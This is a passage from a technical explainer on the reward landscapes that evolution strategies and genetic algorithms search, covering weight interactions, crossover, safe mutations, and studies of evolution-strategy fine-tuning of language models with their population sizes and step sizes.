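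K does not fix which components interact. With 20 components and K = 4, 40 of the 190 pairs can interact if the partners form separate blocks of five. If each component's partners are the next four around a ring, 80 pairs can interact. This arrangement affects the number of peaks. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (2026) finds that landscapes with similar amounts of reciprocal sign epistasis can have very different numbers of peaks.

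### Interacting weights

Weights vary continuously, so their interaction depends on how large the changes are. If an engineer changes one weight by a and another by b, and both changes are small, then

E ≈ a × b × ∂²f/∂w₁∂w₂

The last factor is the mixed second derivative, or how fast the slope along one weight changes as the other weight moves. The formula comes from expanding all four scores around the original policy. The constant terms, the slopes and the curvature along each single weight cancel.

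A tiny network with output w₁ × w₂ and target 1, scored by minus the squared error, reaches its maximum score of 0 at (1, 1). Raising w₁ to 1.1 gives a score of −0.01, and so does lowering w₂ to 0.9. Doing both gives an output of 0.99 and a score of −0.0001. The two separate effects add up to −0.02, so the exact epistasis is −0.0001 − (−0.02) = 0.0199. The mixed second derivative at (1, 1) is −2, so the approximation gives 0.1 × (−0.1) × (−2) = 0.02.

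This is reciprocal sign epistasis, but it doesn't necessarily trap the search. Perfect solutions form a continuous curve, w₁ × w₂ = 1, and mutations that change both weights can move the search along it. The theorem about peaks applies to searches that change one component at a time, whereas Gaussian noise changes every weight at once.

An evolution strategy (ES) with equal noise in all directions also behaves the same whichever directions we choose as axes. Near (1, 1), we can describe the tiny network by two diagonal directions, one that moves both weights the same way and one that moves them opposite ways. The score has a second derivative of −4 along the first and is flat along the second. The mixed derivative is now zero, so the epistasis has disappeared even though the landscape is the same. The noise forms a round cloud with either set of axes, so the search is also the same, and interaction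 between weights therefore need not hurt an ES.

Uneven curvature can slow a search that follows the gradient, and rotating the coordinates doesn't fix this. If the score curves 100 times as strongly in one direction as in another, a gradient step that exactly corrects an error in the steep direction corrects only 1% of an error in the shallow one. At that rate, the shallow error takes 69 steps to halve. Curvature also affects the best choice of sigma.

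CMA-ES deals with this by reshaping its noise. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (2016), a tutorial, compares learning the covariance matrix to learning the inverse of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. On a bowl-shaped problem, this in effect turns a long, tilted valley into a round one, and it can cut the number of evaluations by orders of magnitude. A version that needs less computation adapts only the scale of each weight, using n numbers instead of (n² + n)/2. But *Diagonal Acceleration for Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategies* (2019) notes that this version slows down badly when the valley is both narrow and tilted. Interaction between weights does matter for this version, because its noise can stretch only along the original axes.

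This assumes that the second derivatives exist, but a robot's score can jump at the point where the robot falls over. The smoothed score, which is the average score of all perturbed copies, has no such jumps. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that it is smooth even when the raw score only records right or wrong answers. For an ES, the relevant mixed derivative is therefore that of the smoothed score.

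### Recombination and competing conventions

The tiny network is also perfect at (−1, −1), because the two minus signs cancel. Averaging these weights with the other perfect parent, (1, 1), gives (0, 0), which outputs 0 and scores −1. Taking one weight from each parent gives (1, −1), which outputs −1 and scores −4, because each parent's w₁ gives the right output only with that parent's w₂.

Larger networks have the same problem with the order of their hidden units, the units between input and output. Suppose one unit makes the robot turn left and another makes it turn right. The first parent has them in the order left, right, and the second has them in the order right, left. The two robots behave identically, but a child that takes its first unit from the first parent and its second unit from the second parent can turn only left. This is called the competing conventions problem. *Safe Crossover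 of Neural Networks Through Neuron Alignment* (Uriot and Izzo, 2020) gives the number of equivalent orderings as (n!)^D for D hidden layers of n units each. A network with sixteen hidden layers of eight units, which is small by current standards, has more than 10^73 equivalent orderings.

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), a 2002 method that grows networks from a minimal structure, gives each new connection a historical marking that records its origin. *Combining Neuro-Evolution of Augmenting Topologies with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares this marking to a serial number. During crossover, NEAT lines up connections that have the same number. This takes little computation and works well for parts that two parents inherited from a common ancestor. However, matching by number misses parts with separate origins that do the same job, and two copies of one part can change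 in different ways while keeping the same number.

Uriot and Izzo instead matched units by how they respond to inputs. They ran both parents on the same images, reordered one parent's units so that each corresponded to a unit in the other that responded similarly, and averaged the weights. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard image datasets, ordinary averaging damaged the children, while the aligned children kept their parents' abilities and even had a lower error on validation images. The match is never complete, because some units have no counterpart in the other parent. The result makes it likely that competing conventions are also a problem for robot policies, but the experiments tested only image classifiers.

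Recombination can also help a search find the best solution. *Recombination and peak jumping* (2014) describes a landscape of four components on which 1100 and 0011 are good, but almost everything between them and the best string, 1111, is bad. No uphill path of single changes leads from 0000 to 1111, but a child that takes its first half from 1100 and its second half from 0011 reaches it in one step. This works because each good pair has a fixed place in the string, which isn't true of the parts of two independently evolved networks.

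### Safe mutations

Mutation has its own version of the problem. In a deep network, a small change to an early weight can alter everything after it, while the same change elsewhere does almost nothing. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Mutations for Deep and Recurrent Neural Networks through Output Gradients*, therefore scaled each weight's noise by how much that weight affects the network's output:

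1. While the parent runs, record a sample of its inputs and outputs.
2. Use backpropagation to calculate how strongly the outputs respond to each weight on those inputs. This is the weight's sensitivity.
3. Draw Gaussian noise as usual, and divide each weight's noise by its sensitivity.

If two weights have sensitivities of 10 and 0.1, adding noise of 0.1 to each changes the output by about 1 and 0.01, respectively. Dividing the noise by each weight's sensitivity gives noise of 0.01 and 1, so each weight changes the output by about 0.1. The method uses derivatives of the network but not of the score, and it needs no extra simulator runs. A simpler version without derivatives picks a random direction and scales the whole mutation until the output changes by a set amount.

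The tests used a simple evolutionary algorithm without crossover. In one, a network with 16 hidden layers and 1,266 weights steered a wheeled robot through a maze. Lehman and colleagues scored the robot by its remaining distance along the correct route, so that deception would not interfere. Mutation using the most careful calculation of sensitivity solved the maze in all 20 runs. It was ahead of ordinary mutation after 60,000 evaluations, but its final lead was not statistically significant. A calculation that needed less computation did no better than ordinary mutation in this test, but clearly beat it on networks of 32, 64 and 101 layers in the same maze. Methods based on derivatives also beat ordinary mutation in two mazes that the policy had to navigate from images. The overall evidence for using sensitivity is convincing, but Lehman and colleagues could not say which version would suit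 a new task.

Sensitivity is measured for each weight separately, so dividing a mutation by it does not correct for interactions between weights. A mutation is "safe" if the child behaves much like its parent, whether or not the engineer intended that behavior. If a parent dives across the room, for example, safe mutation helps its children do the same.

### Measurements on trained policies

Lehman and colleagues measured how fragile trained networks are. They took networks trained to tell whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones, and applied 50 further mutations of every kind to each. The networks kept significantly more of their performance under the derivative-based mutations than under ordinary ones. This is direct evidence of unequal sensitivity, but not of epistasis, because showing epistasis would require testing changes separately and together.

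Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, measured something closer to curvature. They used ES to train a language model with 7 billion weights on Sudoku and on an arithmetic game, saved copies along the way, and perturbed each copy in 300 random directions by varying amounts. Before training, larger perturbations spread the scores out but left the average about the same. After 100 rounds of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the average. After 500 rounds on Sudoku, perturbations of the size used in training put scores several standard deviations below the unperturbed copy's.

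ES nevertheless kept improving the model, even when all 30 of its noisy copies were worse than the parent. Dailey and colleagues explain this by the geometry of high dimensions. All the copies lie at nearly the same distance from the parent, so curvature equal in all directions lowers all their scores by about the same amount. The update subtracts the average score, which removes this shared drop and leaves the differences between directions.

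Two models with very different epistasis could have the same average loss under small noise, because that average depends only on the curvature along each weight separately. The mixed derivatives, which measure interactions between weights, drop out because the noise on each weight is independent, so the product of the noise on any two weights averages to zero.

There is also indirect evidence that curvature in language models is uneven. "Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning" notes that the learning rates people use look far too high for the worst curvature the smoothed score could have. It suggests that the average curvature matters instead, and that this average is much lower because the Hessian's eigenvalues fall off quickly, so a few directions curve strongly and most hardly curve at all.

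So the yeast result has no equivalent in these experiments, and applying the theorem about peaks to a trained policy is still an analogy. In principle, testing a pair of weights directly takes only four scores. A network with a million weights has about 500 billion pairs, but an engineer could sample them. Noise is the bigger obstacle. Suppose the mixed derivative is 2 and she changes each weight by 0.01, so the epistasis is 0.0002. If the score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1, she must run each of the four policies a million times just to make the noise in her estimate as small as the effect.

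## The reward landscapes of neural-network policies

Scoring a policy's weights pair by pair takes too many runs, so researchers map its landscape more coarsely. They start from a trained policy, move its weights along a line or in random directions, and record the score at each point. The best-known maps of small control policies, such as the walking robot's, date from 2022 and 2023. Maps of language models are newer and suggest that their landscapes are much easier to search.

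### Cliffs and plateaus in control tasks

Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) drew such maps for 27 widely used reinforcement-learning environments in *Cliff Diving*. In tasks that seldom give any reward, large parts of the map are plateaus, where neighbouring policies all score the same. Moving the weights along the policy gradient often led to cliffs, where the score suddenly drops. For example, a slightly longer stride might make a walking robot fall on its second step. Updates from A2C, an older policy-gradient method, often went over these cliffs and ended up among low-scoring policies. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits how much each update can change the policy, avoided the cliffs.

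Such a map shows one or two directions out of thousands or more. A path around a cliff may exist in a direction nobody plotted, just as widening the robot's stance opened a path between two peaks.

In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) generated many possible next updates to a policy and scored the policy after each one. In some regions, which they call noisy neighbourhoods, these scores varied widely. Two policies with the same score can therefore differ in how likely the next update is to ruin them. The researchers also found simple paths through the weights from noisy neighbourhoods to more stable regions, and an engineer can move a fragile policy along these paths.

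Some landscapes are so jagged that they have no slope at all. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, traced this to chaos in the robot's movements. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Two policies have weights that differ by a tiny amount δ. If the system is chaotic, the gap between the robots' movements grows exponentially, to about δe^(λt) after t steps. The rate λ is called the maximal Lyapunov exponent.
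2. After T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps, the two robots are doing unrelated things, so their later rewards can differ completely.
3. Discounting multiplies the rewards from step T onward by at least γ^T, where γ is the discount factor. The scores can therefore differ by about γ^T, which equals δ^(−ln γ/λ).

If that exponent is below 1, the difference in score shrinks more slowly than the difference in weights, and the slope between the two policies can grow without limit as they get closer. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, the exponent is about 0.5, so making a change in the weights 100 times smaller may make the change in score only 10 times smaller. The gradient that policy-gradient methods estimate then doesn't exist. An evolution strategy (ES) climbs a smoothed score that still has a gradient, which is an argument for using ES on chaotic tasks. But the result describes what can happen in certain classes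 of task, and a robot that moves steadily need not be chaotic.

### What random guessing says about a benchmark

Very crude searches do well on some standard benchmarks, even though these maps make control look hard. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio reported in 2001 that random guessing solved some of the benchmark problems of the time (cited in Gan and Isola, 2026, *Neural Thickets*). They took this to mean that the benchmarks were too easy.

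In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) generated large numbers of networks with random weights and scored them, without training, on classic control tasks to measure how hard the tasks were. Small networks often did well, and the researchers concluded that a few popular benchmarks are trivial. If one random network in 1,000 solves a task, 3,000 guesses will find a solution 95% of the time. Almost any search method will succeed on such a task, so success on it doesn't show that the method is good.

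Harder benchmarks could be solved with simpler policies than people had assumed. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained linear policies, in which the force on each joint is a weighted sum of the observations. The policy for the simulated humanoid, with 376 observations and 17 forces, has 6,392 weights. Their random search matched the best sample efficiency of the time on the standard walking and running tasks, and took at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing method. Results varied widely across hundreds of random seeds, so comparisons based on a few seeds, which were common then, could easily mislead.

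Linear policies can still score well without walking well. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) had already reported that simple policies trained on these tasks from a narrow range of starting positions were fragile, and that a wider range made them more robust. The standard benchmarks used narrow ranges, so a policy's score on them is little evidence of whether a robot could recover from a push.

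Random guessing can solve a benchmark even when its reward landscape is jagged, because good policies can fill a large enough share of the search space for guessing to work while reward still drops sharply at the edges of the regions they fill. The control results come from small networks with random starting weights or from policies trained on a single task, whereas language models start from weights that already encode a great deal.

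### Countdown: 30 copies and billions of weights

Salimans and colleagues used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with around a million weights. In theory, larger networks seemed impractical; Qiu and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis in which the amount of search needed grows with the square of the number of weights. They nevertheless applied ES to language models with up to 8 billion weights, using only 30 noisy copies per update.

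Qiu and colleagues tested mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They started from seven Qwen and Llama models and used N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005 for every ES run. They compared ES with PPO and several forms of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning method now common for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and uses backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. For each model, they tried a small grid of PPO and GRPO settings and kept the best.

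The first version of the paper, from September 2025, compared ES with PPO and one implementation of GRPO. The version of February 2026 adds a second implementation and a variant called Dr.GRPO. This table shows the percentage of puzzles solved:

| Model | Before training | Best rival, first version | Best rival, later version | ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
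| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0 | 32.5 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 14.5 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 39.4 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES still wins on all seven models, but its average lead over the best rival fell from 14.4 points to 7.0. The first version argued that PPO and GRPO couldn't start improving the smallest model because it was too weak, whereas ES could. With the newer implementations, the rivals come within a point of ES on that model. So the implementation of GRPO matters at least as much here as the choice between GRPO and ES.

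*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026), from a separate group, reports a smaller gap. The group trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested it on 2,000 others. The model solved 20.5% before training, 74.5% after GRPO, and 78.6% after 300 rounds of ES. The size of ES's advantage is therefore uncertain, but both groups found that ES works with only 30 copies, which is the result that needs explaining.

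### Why so few copies might be enough

Suppose a model has d weights, ES uses N copies of it, and the score rises steadily in one direction. Measured in units of the learning rate, each update moves the weights about 1 unit in that direction and about √(d/N) units at right angles to it. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, ES moves the model about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one, the same ratio Dailey and colleagues report.

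The useful part of the noise does not depend on the number of weights. Each copy's noise moves it partly along the useful direction, and the scores show which copies moved the right way. More weights add more irrelevant movement, so we still need to explain why this movement does so little damage.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar geometry. It argues that most of the update lies at right angles to the best direction, and that searching all the weights directly is therefore "ineffective and unstable" at the scale of language models. It proposes searching a much smaller space of directions relevant to the task. Its account of the geometry is right, but its conclusion follows only if the irrelevant movement harms performance, and the Countdown results suggest that it often doesn't.

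**Low intrinsic dimension** is the oldest of three explanations. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) let a network's weights move from their starting values only within a random subspace of k dimensions, and raised k until the network reached 90% of its usual performance. Recognising handwritten digits took about 750 dimensions for a network with almost 200,000 weights, while balancing a pole took 4. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer, 2021) used a similar method on pretrained language models. Training only 200 numbers brought RoBERTa to 90% of its full performance on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models needed fewer dimensions.

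If a random subspace of 200 dimensions contains a good solution, good solutions must extend in nearly every other direction. This helps explain why so much of the noise does no harm. But these experiments used gradients to train the 200 numbers, so they don't show how many noisy copies a search needs. Qiu and colleagues suggest low intrinsic dimension only as a possibility.

In *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the explanation that **a few directions of high curvature** determine most of the improvement, that the rest are nearly flat, and that the number of steep directions does not grow in proportion to the model.

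One prediction is that the score can rise and then fall even when no setting changes. Errors shrink quickly in steep directions, so the score improves quickly at first. Meanwhile, noise slowly builds up in the many flat directions and eventually lowers the score by more than the remaining gains raise it. Liang and colleagues simulated this on an artificial landscape with 16 steep directions and 112 flatter ones, and saw the same rise and fall when they trained language models with ES. On Countdown, larger populations delayed the fall and made it smaller, but didn't prevent it. The score on the training questions fell too, so ordinary overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

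Liang and colleagues also tested how easy it is to find an improvement by chance. They took four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, made 240 noisy copies of each at every noise level, and scored the copies on 320 fixed questions from each of three tests. The best score among N copies rises quickly as N grows, then levels off at about 30 to 40 copies for every model size. They take this as evidence that larger models don't need larger populations.

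The flattening is weak evidence for their theory. As they acknowledge, the best of N random draws flattens like this in general. If the scores simply followed a bell curve, the best of 29 would on average already be 90% as far above the mean as the best of 50, the largest population they used. The absence of any shift with model size is more informative, and so is the share of copies that beat the original. This table shows that share, in percent, for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems in mathematics:

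| σ | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 86.7 | 29.6 | 65.4 |
| 0.0003 | 3.3 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 43.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0 | 44.2 | 29.2 | 10.8 |
| 0.003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Improvements are common for the three larger models when the noise is small. Even for the smallest model, 8 of 240 copies improved at σ = 0.0003, so a population of 30 has about a two-in-three chance of including at least one improved copy. The improvements can be tiny. The 7-billion-weight model already answered 94% of the 320 questions correctly, and at σ = 0.0001 the average copy answered about one more correctly. Some of that gain may come from borderline answers changing at random.

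Gan and Isola's explanation is that there are many good solutions near the pretrained weights. They define solution density as the probability that a randomly perturbed copy of a model beats the original by at least a chosen margin. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, perturbed at a scale of σ = 0.005, the density rose steadily with size. They compare finding a solution near a small model to finding a needle in a haystack, and describe large models as surrounded by a thicket of solutions.

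In a small experiment by Gan and Isola, varied pretraining produced the thicket. They made 1,000 noisy copies of a network whose task was to continue simple curves, and checked whether any copy continued a straight line well. When the network was untrained, no copy did. When it had been trained on waves, lines, steps and other shapes, many did. When it had been trained only on lines, it was already nearly perfect, so no perturbation could help.

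If good solutions are that common, a search hardly needs to learn from one round to the next. Gan and Isola therefore tested RandOpt, which makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, keeps the best 50, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. It mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same amount of training computation, on models with up to 8 billion weights. But running 50 models for every answer takes a lot of computation. Gan and Isola also attribute part of the gain to better formatting rather than better reasoning, and formatting can raise a score without making the model better at the task being tested.

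The models in the thicket also differ widely from one another. Gan and Isola scored 500 copies on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, and found that most were specialists, with a copy that did unusually well on one task often doing badly on another. Copies that score equally well on one task can therefore behave very differently in other ways, and it is partly luck which of them the search picks.

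Gan and Isola's numbers are hard to reconcile with those of Liang and colleagues. On GSM8K, Liang's group found no improving copy for any model at σ = 0.003, but Gan and Isola report many at 0.005. The share of improving copies in Liang's results also doesn't rise steadily with model size. The two groups may have prompted the models or extracted their answers differently, and Gan and Isola warn that small changes in style and formatting can affect these benchmarks. Until someone runs both protocols on the same models, the claim that density rises steadily with size remains uncertain.

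A more basic problem with using density to explain ES is that ES can improve a model even when every copy is worse than the original, as Dailey and colleagues found. Density explains why RandOpt works, because RandOpt has to find good copies. Flat directions explain ES better, and they would also help to explain why good solutions are common.

The number of copies needed also depends on the score, which explains part of the disagreement about population size. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* notes that earlier work needed only a single pair of copies when the score measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. Scores that record only right or wrong seemed to require about 30 copies, because two copies often get the same score and then provide no information.

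### Almost all of the movement is noise

Comparing how far ES and GRPO move a model's weights provides direct evidence for flat directions. Hoy and colleagues used each method to train Qwen3-4B on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in sequence, then measured the distance from the original weights.

ES moved the model about 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. In directions that don't affect the score, each update is pure noise, and after T updates the noise adds up to a distance of

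√(α²dT/N)

With their α of 0.00075, 30 copies, 100 updates per task and about 4 billion weights, the formula gives almost exactly the distances they measured:

| After training on | Random-walk formula | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

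No term in the formula depends on the tasks. Nearly all the distance is accumulated noise, and the part due to learning is too small to show in the total. The model still solved 75.1% of the Countdown puzzles after the first 100 updates, so most directions must be nearly flat for Countdown, though not necessarily for other abilities, some of which the model partly lost.

The two methods also spread their changes differently. After training on Countdown, GRPO left 88% of the weights essentially unchanged, while ES left only 3.8%. Stable rank measures how many directions a change effectively uses, and for a typical weight matrix it was about 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO. The overall changes made by the two methods were nearly at right angles to each other.

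Although the two solutions are far apart, Hoy and colleagues found no valley between them. They tested three evenly spaced mixtures of the ES and GRPO weights, and these scored close to or above a straight line between the two endpoint scores. The two methods therefore ended on the same broad plateau, at least along this line, rather than on separate peaks. Three points could miss a narrow dip, but they would have shown a broad barrier.

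Moving the original model gradually toward the GRPO solution raised accuracy quickly, but accuracy fell soon after the model passed that solution. Moving it toward the ES solution raised accuracy slowly, over a far greater distance. On general tests not used in training, moving in the ES direction had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. This would be expected if ES combined a small useful change with a large random one.

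Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that ES moved four other models 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. They then undid the changes, starting with the smallest, and accuracy on the training task held up until they had undone most of them. They conclude that a small subset of larger changes produces the gains. But even the remaining changes are mostly noise when measured by distance. In the smallest Qwen model they tested, undoing 92% of the changes reduced the distance only from 1.9% to 1.2% of the length of the original weight vector, which is still 26 times as far as GRPO moved the model.

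### Which problems each method solves

Models that solve about the same number of problems may solve different ones. Researchers test for this by letting a model try each problem several times. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt is correct, and Pass@32 is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is. If a model always gives the same answer to a problem, the two scores are equal, but a model that tries many approaches can have a Pass@32 much higher than its Pass@1.

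Ba and colleagues trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on that and five other tasks. They trained a fourth model on a harder set of mathematical problems and tested it on four mathematics tests. ES and GRPO used about the same amount of computation. The averages, in percent, were:

| Model | Pass@1: before | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: before | GRPO | ES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
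| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO has a higher Pass@1 than ES for every model, but a lower Pass@32. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, training on GSM8K with GRPO lowered the model's Pass@32. GRPO tends to concentrate probability on answers that already work, so the model samples rarer correct answers less often.

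Ba and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why ES might avoid this. If two noisy copies of a model solve a problem 10% and 50% of the time, trying each copy once solves it 55% of the time, while trying a single model with the same 30% average twice solves it only 51% of the time. A varied population can therefore solve more problems, but ES keeps only the central model. Ba and colleagues prove that this model's chance of solving a problem in several attempts rises if a mixture that gives better copies more weight beats the original model by a large enough margin and the central model's success rates stay close enough to the mixture's. Researchers still have to measure whether ES has improved a real model.

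The measured differences are consistent but small, often about a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, ES hardly changed the averages, and Pass@1 ended slightly below its starting value, so ES may have preserved the model's range only by teaching it very little. Llama-3.2-3B is a better example, because both of its averages rose. Running one method after the other gives intermediate results. On the harder mathematics, training half with ES and then half with GRPO reached a Pass@1 of 52.3% and the highest Pass@32 of all, 79.2%.

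### Training from scratch

All of these language-model results start from pretrained weights. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) also trained a language model from random weights. They found they needed very large populations, and used up to hundreds of thousands of copies, compared with the 30 Qiu and colleagues needed for fine-tuning.

The EGGROLL method makes such populations practical by simplifying the noise. For a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, ordinary ES draws m × n random numbers per copy. EGGROLL instead draws two thin matrices with r columns each and multiplies them, which takes only r(m + n) random numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 1, it draws 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each copy's noise covers very few directions, but the update adds up the noise from many copies, so it can cover many.

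The need for large populations fits Gan and Isola's untrained network, which had no good solutions nearby. It also fits a trend within fine-tuning, where shrinking the population reduced reward less for larger models. Ba and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with populations of 8 to 64. After 300 updates, the 0.5-billion-weight model's reward was 3.5 points lower with a population of 16 than with 64, but the gap was only 0.5 points for the 1.5-billion-weight model and 0.3 points for the 3-billion-weight model. The larger models started closer to a perfect score, which left less room for a gap, so the trend may be weaker than it looks.

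Pretraining therefore seems to matter more than the number of weights. If the engineer's robot starts from random weights, the Countdown result gives her no reason to expect that 30 copies will be enough, even though her network is thousands of times smaller than the language models.

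## How step size, population size and selection change what is found

An engineer who trains a robot with an evolution strategy (ES) has to choose a perturbation scale σ and a number of noisy copies N. She could instead use a genetic algorithm (GA). Even on the same landscape, these choices can change which policy the search ends on, as well as how fast it gets there.

### The smoothed score

ES climbs the smoothed score, which is the average score of all the noisy copies it might draw around its current weights θ:

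J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)]

Here f is the raw score, ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 on every weight, and E is the average over that noise. ES can estimate the slope of J without differentiating f, for the following reason:

1. Write the average as an integral, J(θ) = ∫ f(z) p(z) dz, where z is a copy's weights and p is the bell curve centred on θ.
2. Only p depends on θ. Moving the centre changes how likely each copy is, but not what it scores.
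3. The gradient of the bell curve with respect to its centre is p(z) × (z − θ)/σ². Since z = θ + σε, this equals p(z) × ε/σ.
4. So ∇J(θ) = (1/σ) × E[f(θ + σε) ε], which N copies estimate as (1/(Nσ)) × Σ f(θ + σεₙ) εₙ.

The only derivative in this argument is that of the bell curve, so f can have cliffs and plateaus. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the expected result, because the noise averages to zero, but can make the estimate much less variable. Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, also draw their noise in opposite pairs, ε and −ε, so anything that changes both scores in a pair equally cancels out.

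Smoothing lowers narrow peaks more than wide ones. In one dimension, a bell-shaped peak of height h and width w has a smoothed height of h × w/√(w² + σ²). Suppose a dive scores 15 metres but works only within a narrow range of weights (w = 0.02), while a walk scores 9 metres over a wide range (w = 0.5). These numbers are invented:

| σ | Smoothed dive | Smoothed walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 15.0 m | 9.0 m |
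| 0.01 | 13.4 m | 9.0 m |
| 0.03 | 8.3 m | 9.0 m |
| 0.1 | 2.9 m | 8.8 m |

The walk becomes the higher peak once σ exceeds about 0.027, although neither policy has changed. The effect compounds with more weights, because the peak shrinks by such a factor for every direction in which it is narrow, while flat directions don't lower it. A peak whose width equals σ in one direction keeps 71% of its height, but one whose width equals σ in 20 directions keeps only about a thousandth.

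This is why ES tends toward wide regions, where most copies score well. But it climbs from wherever it starts, so it may never reach the highest point of the smoothed score. Smoothing would favour the dive if that had the wide peak.

### What a larger sigma gains and loses

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, compared ES with ordinary gradient-following on five landscapes with two weights each. In four of them, the value of σ changed where ES ended up:

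| Landscape | Large σ | Small σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rising ridge that gets steadily thinner | Stops early (0.12) | Gets further along (0.0005) |
| A slope interrupted by small peaks | Passes them and reaches the top (0.16) | Stays on the first small peak (0.002) |
| A hill with a hole at the summit | Settles in the hole (0.16) | Settles on the edge of the hole (0.002) |
| A strip of zero scores with better ground beyond | Crosses the strip (0.18) | Stops at the strip |

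The gradient-follower behaved like ES with a small σ, except that it followed the thinning ridge all the way. Adding momentum, which carries a search onward in its recent direction, got it across the strip of zeros. But momentum also carried it over the edge on the fifth landscape, which had nothing beyond the strip. ES with a large σ stayed where it was on that landscape because none of its copies found anything better.

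On the hill with the hole, ES centres itself in the hole because its copies land on the high ground around it. The central policy scores zero, yet it is usually the one an engineer puts in the robot, so she should score it separately from the copies.

To test whether real policies show the same tendency, Lehman and colleagues trained networks with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. They took ten policies each from ES, a GA and the policy-gradient method TRPO, all scoring about 6,000. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each policy and ran each copy 100 times. They measured a policy's robustness as the median score of its copies divided by its own score.

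Lehman and colleagues added noise of 0.02 to every weight and found that the ES policies were significantly more robust than those from the GA or TRPO. The GA had trained with much smaller mutations, of 0.00224, because larger ones destabilised it. Its policies were less robust than the ES policies even when tested with those smaller mutations. TRPO's policies were more robust than the GA's, although TRPO adds no noise to the weights.

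This is good evidence that ES finds different policies from the competing methods, but it has two limits. Every policy received noise of the same absolute size, so a method that produced larger weights would look more robust. Also, a policy that tolerates altered weights may not tolerate a push or a slippery floor. Lehman and colleagues only speculated that the two are linked.

### Noise, curvature and the best sigma

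If a large σ blurs the landscape, it might seem best to make σ as small as the computer allows. Dailey and colleagues explain why this fails with a model of a single ES update. It treats the landscape around the current weights as a slope that curves downward, with some noise in every measured score. The expected gain is approximately

α‖g‖² / √(‖g‖² + σ² tr[Q²]/2 + s²/σ²) − α² tr[Q]/(2N)

where α is the learning rate, ‖g‖ the steepness of the slope, s the standard deviation of the noise in each score, and Q the table of downward curvatures. The trace tr[Q] adds up the curvature in all directions, and tr[Q²] adds up its square.

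The term before the minus sign is the progress up the slope. ES divides the scores by their spread, which comes from the slope, the curvature and the measurement noise. Only the slope indicates which direction raises the score. When σ is small, the copies are so alike that most of the spread comes from noise, and when σ is large, they are so far from the current policy that most of it comes from curvature.

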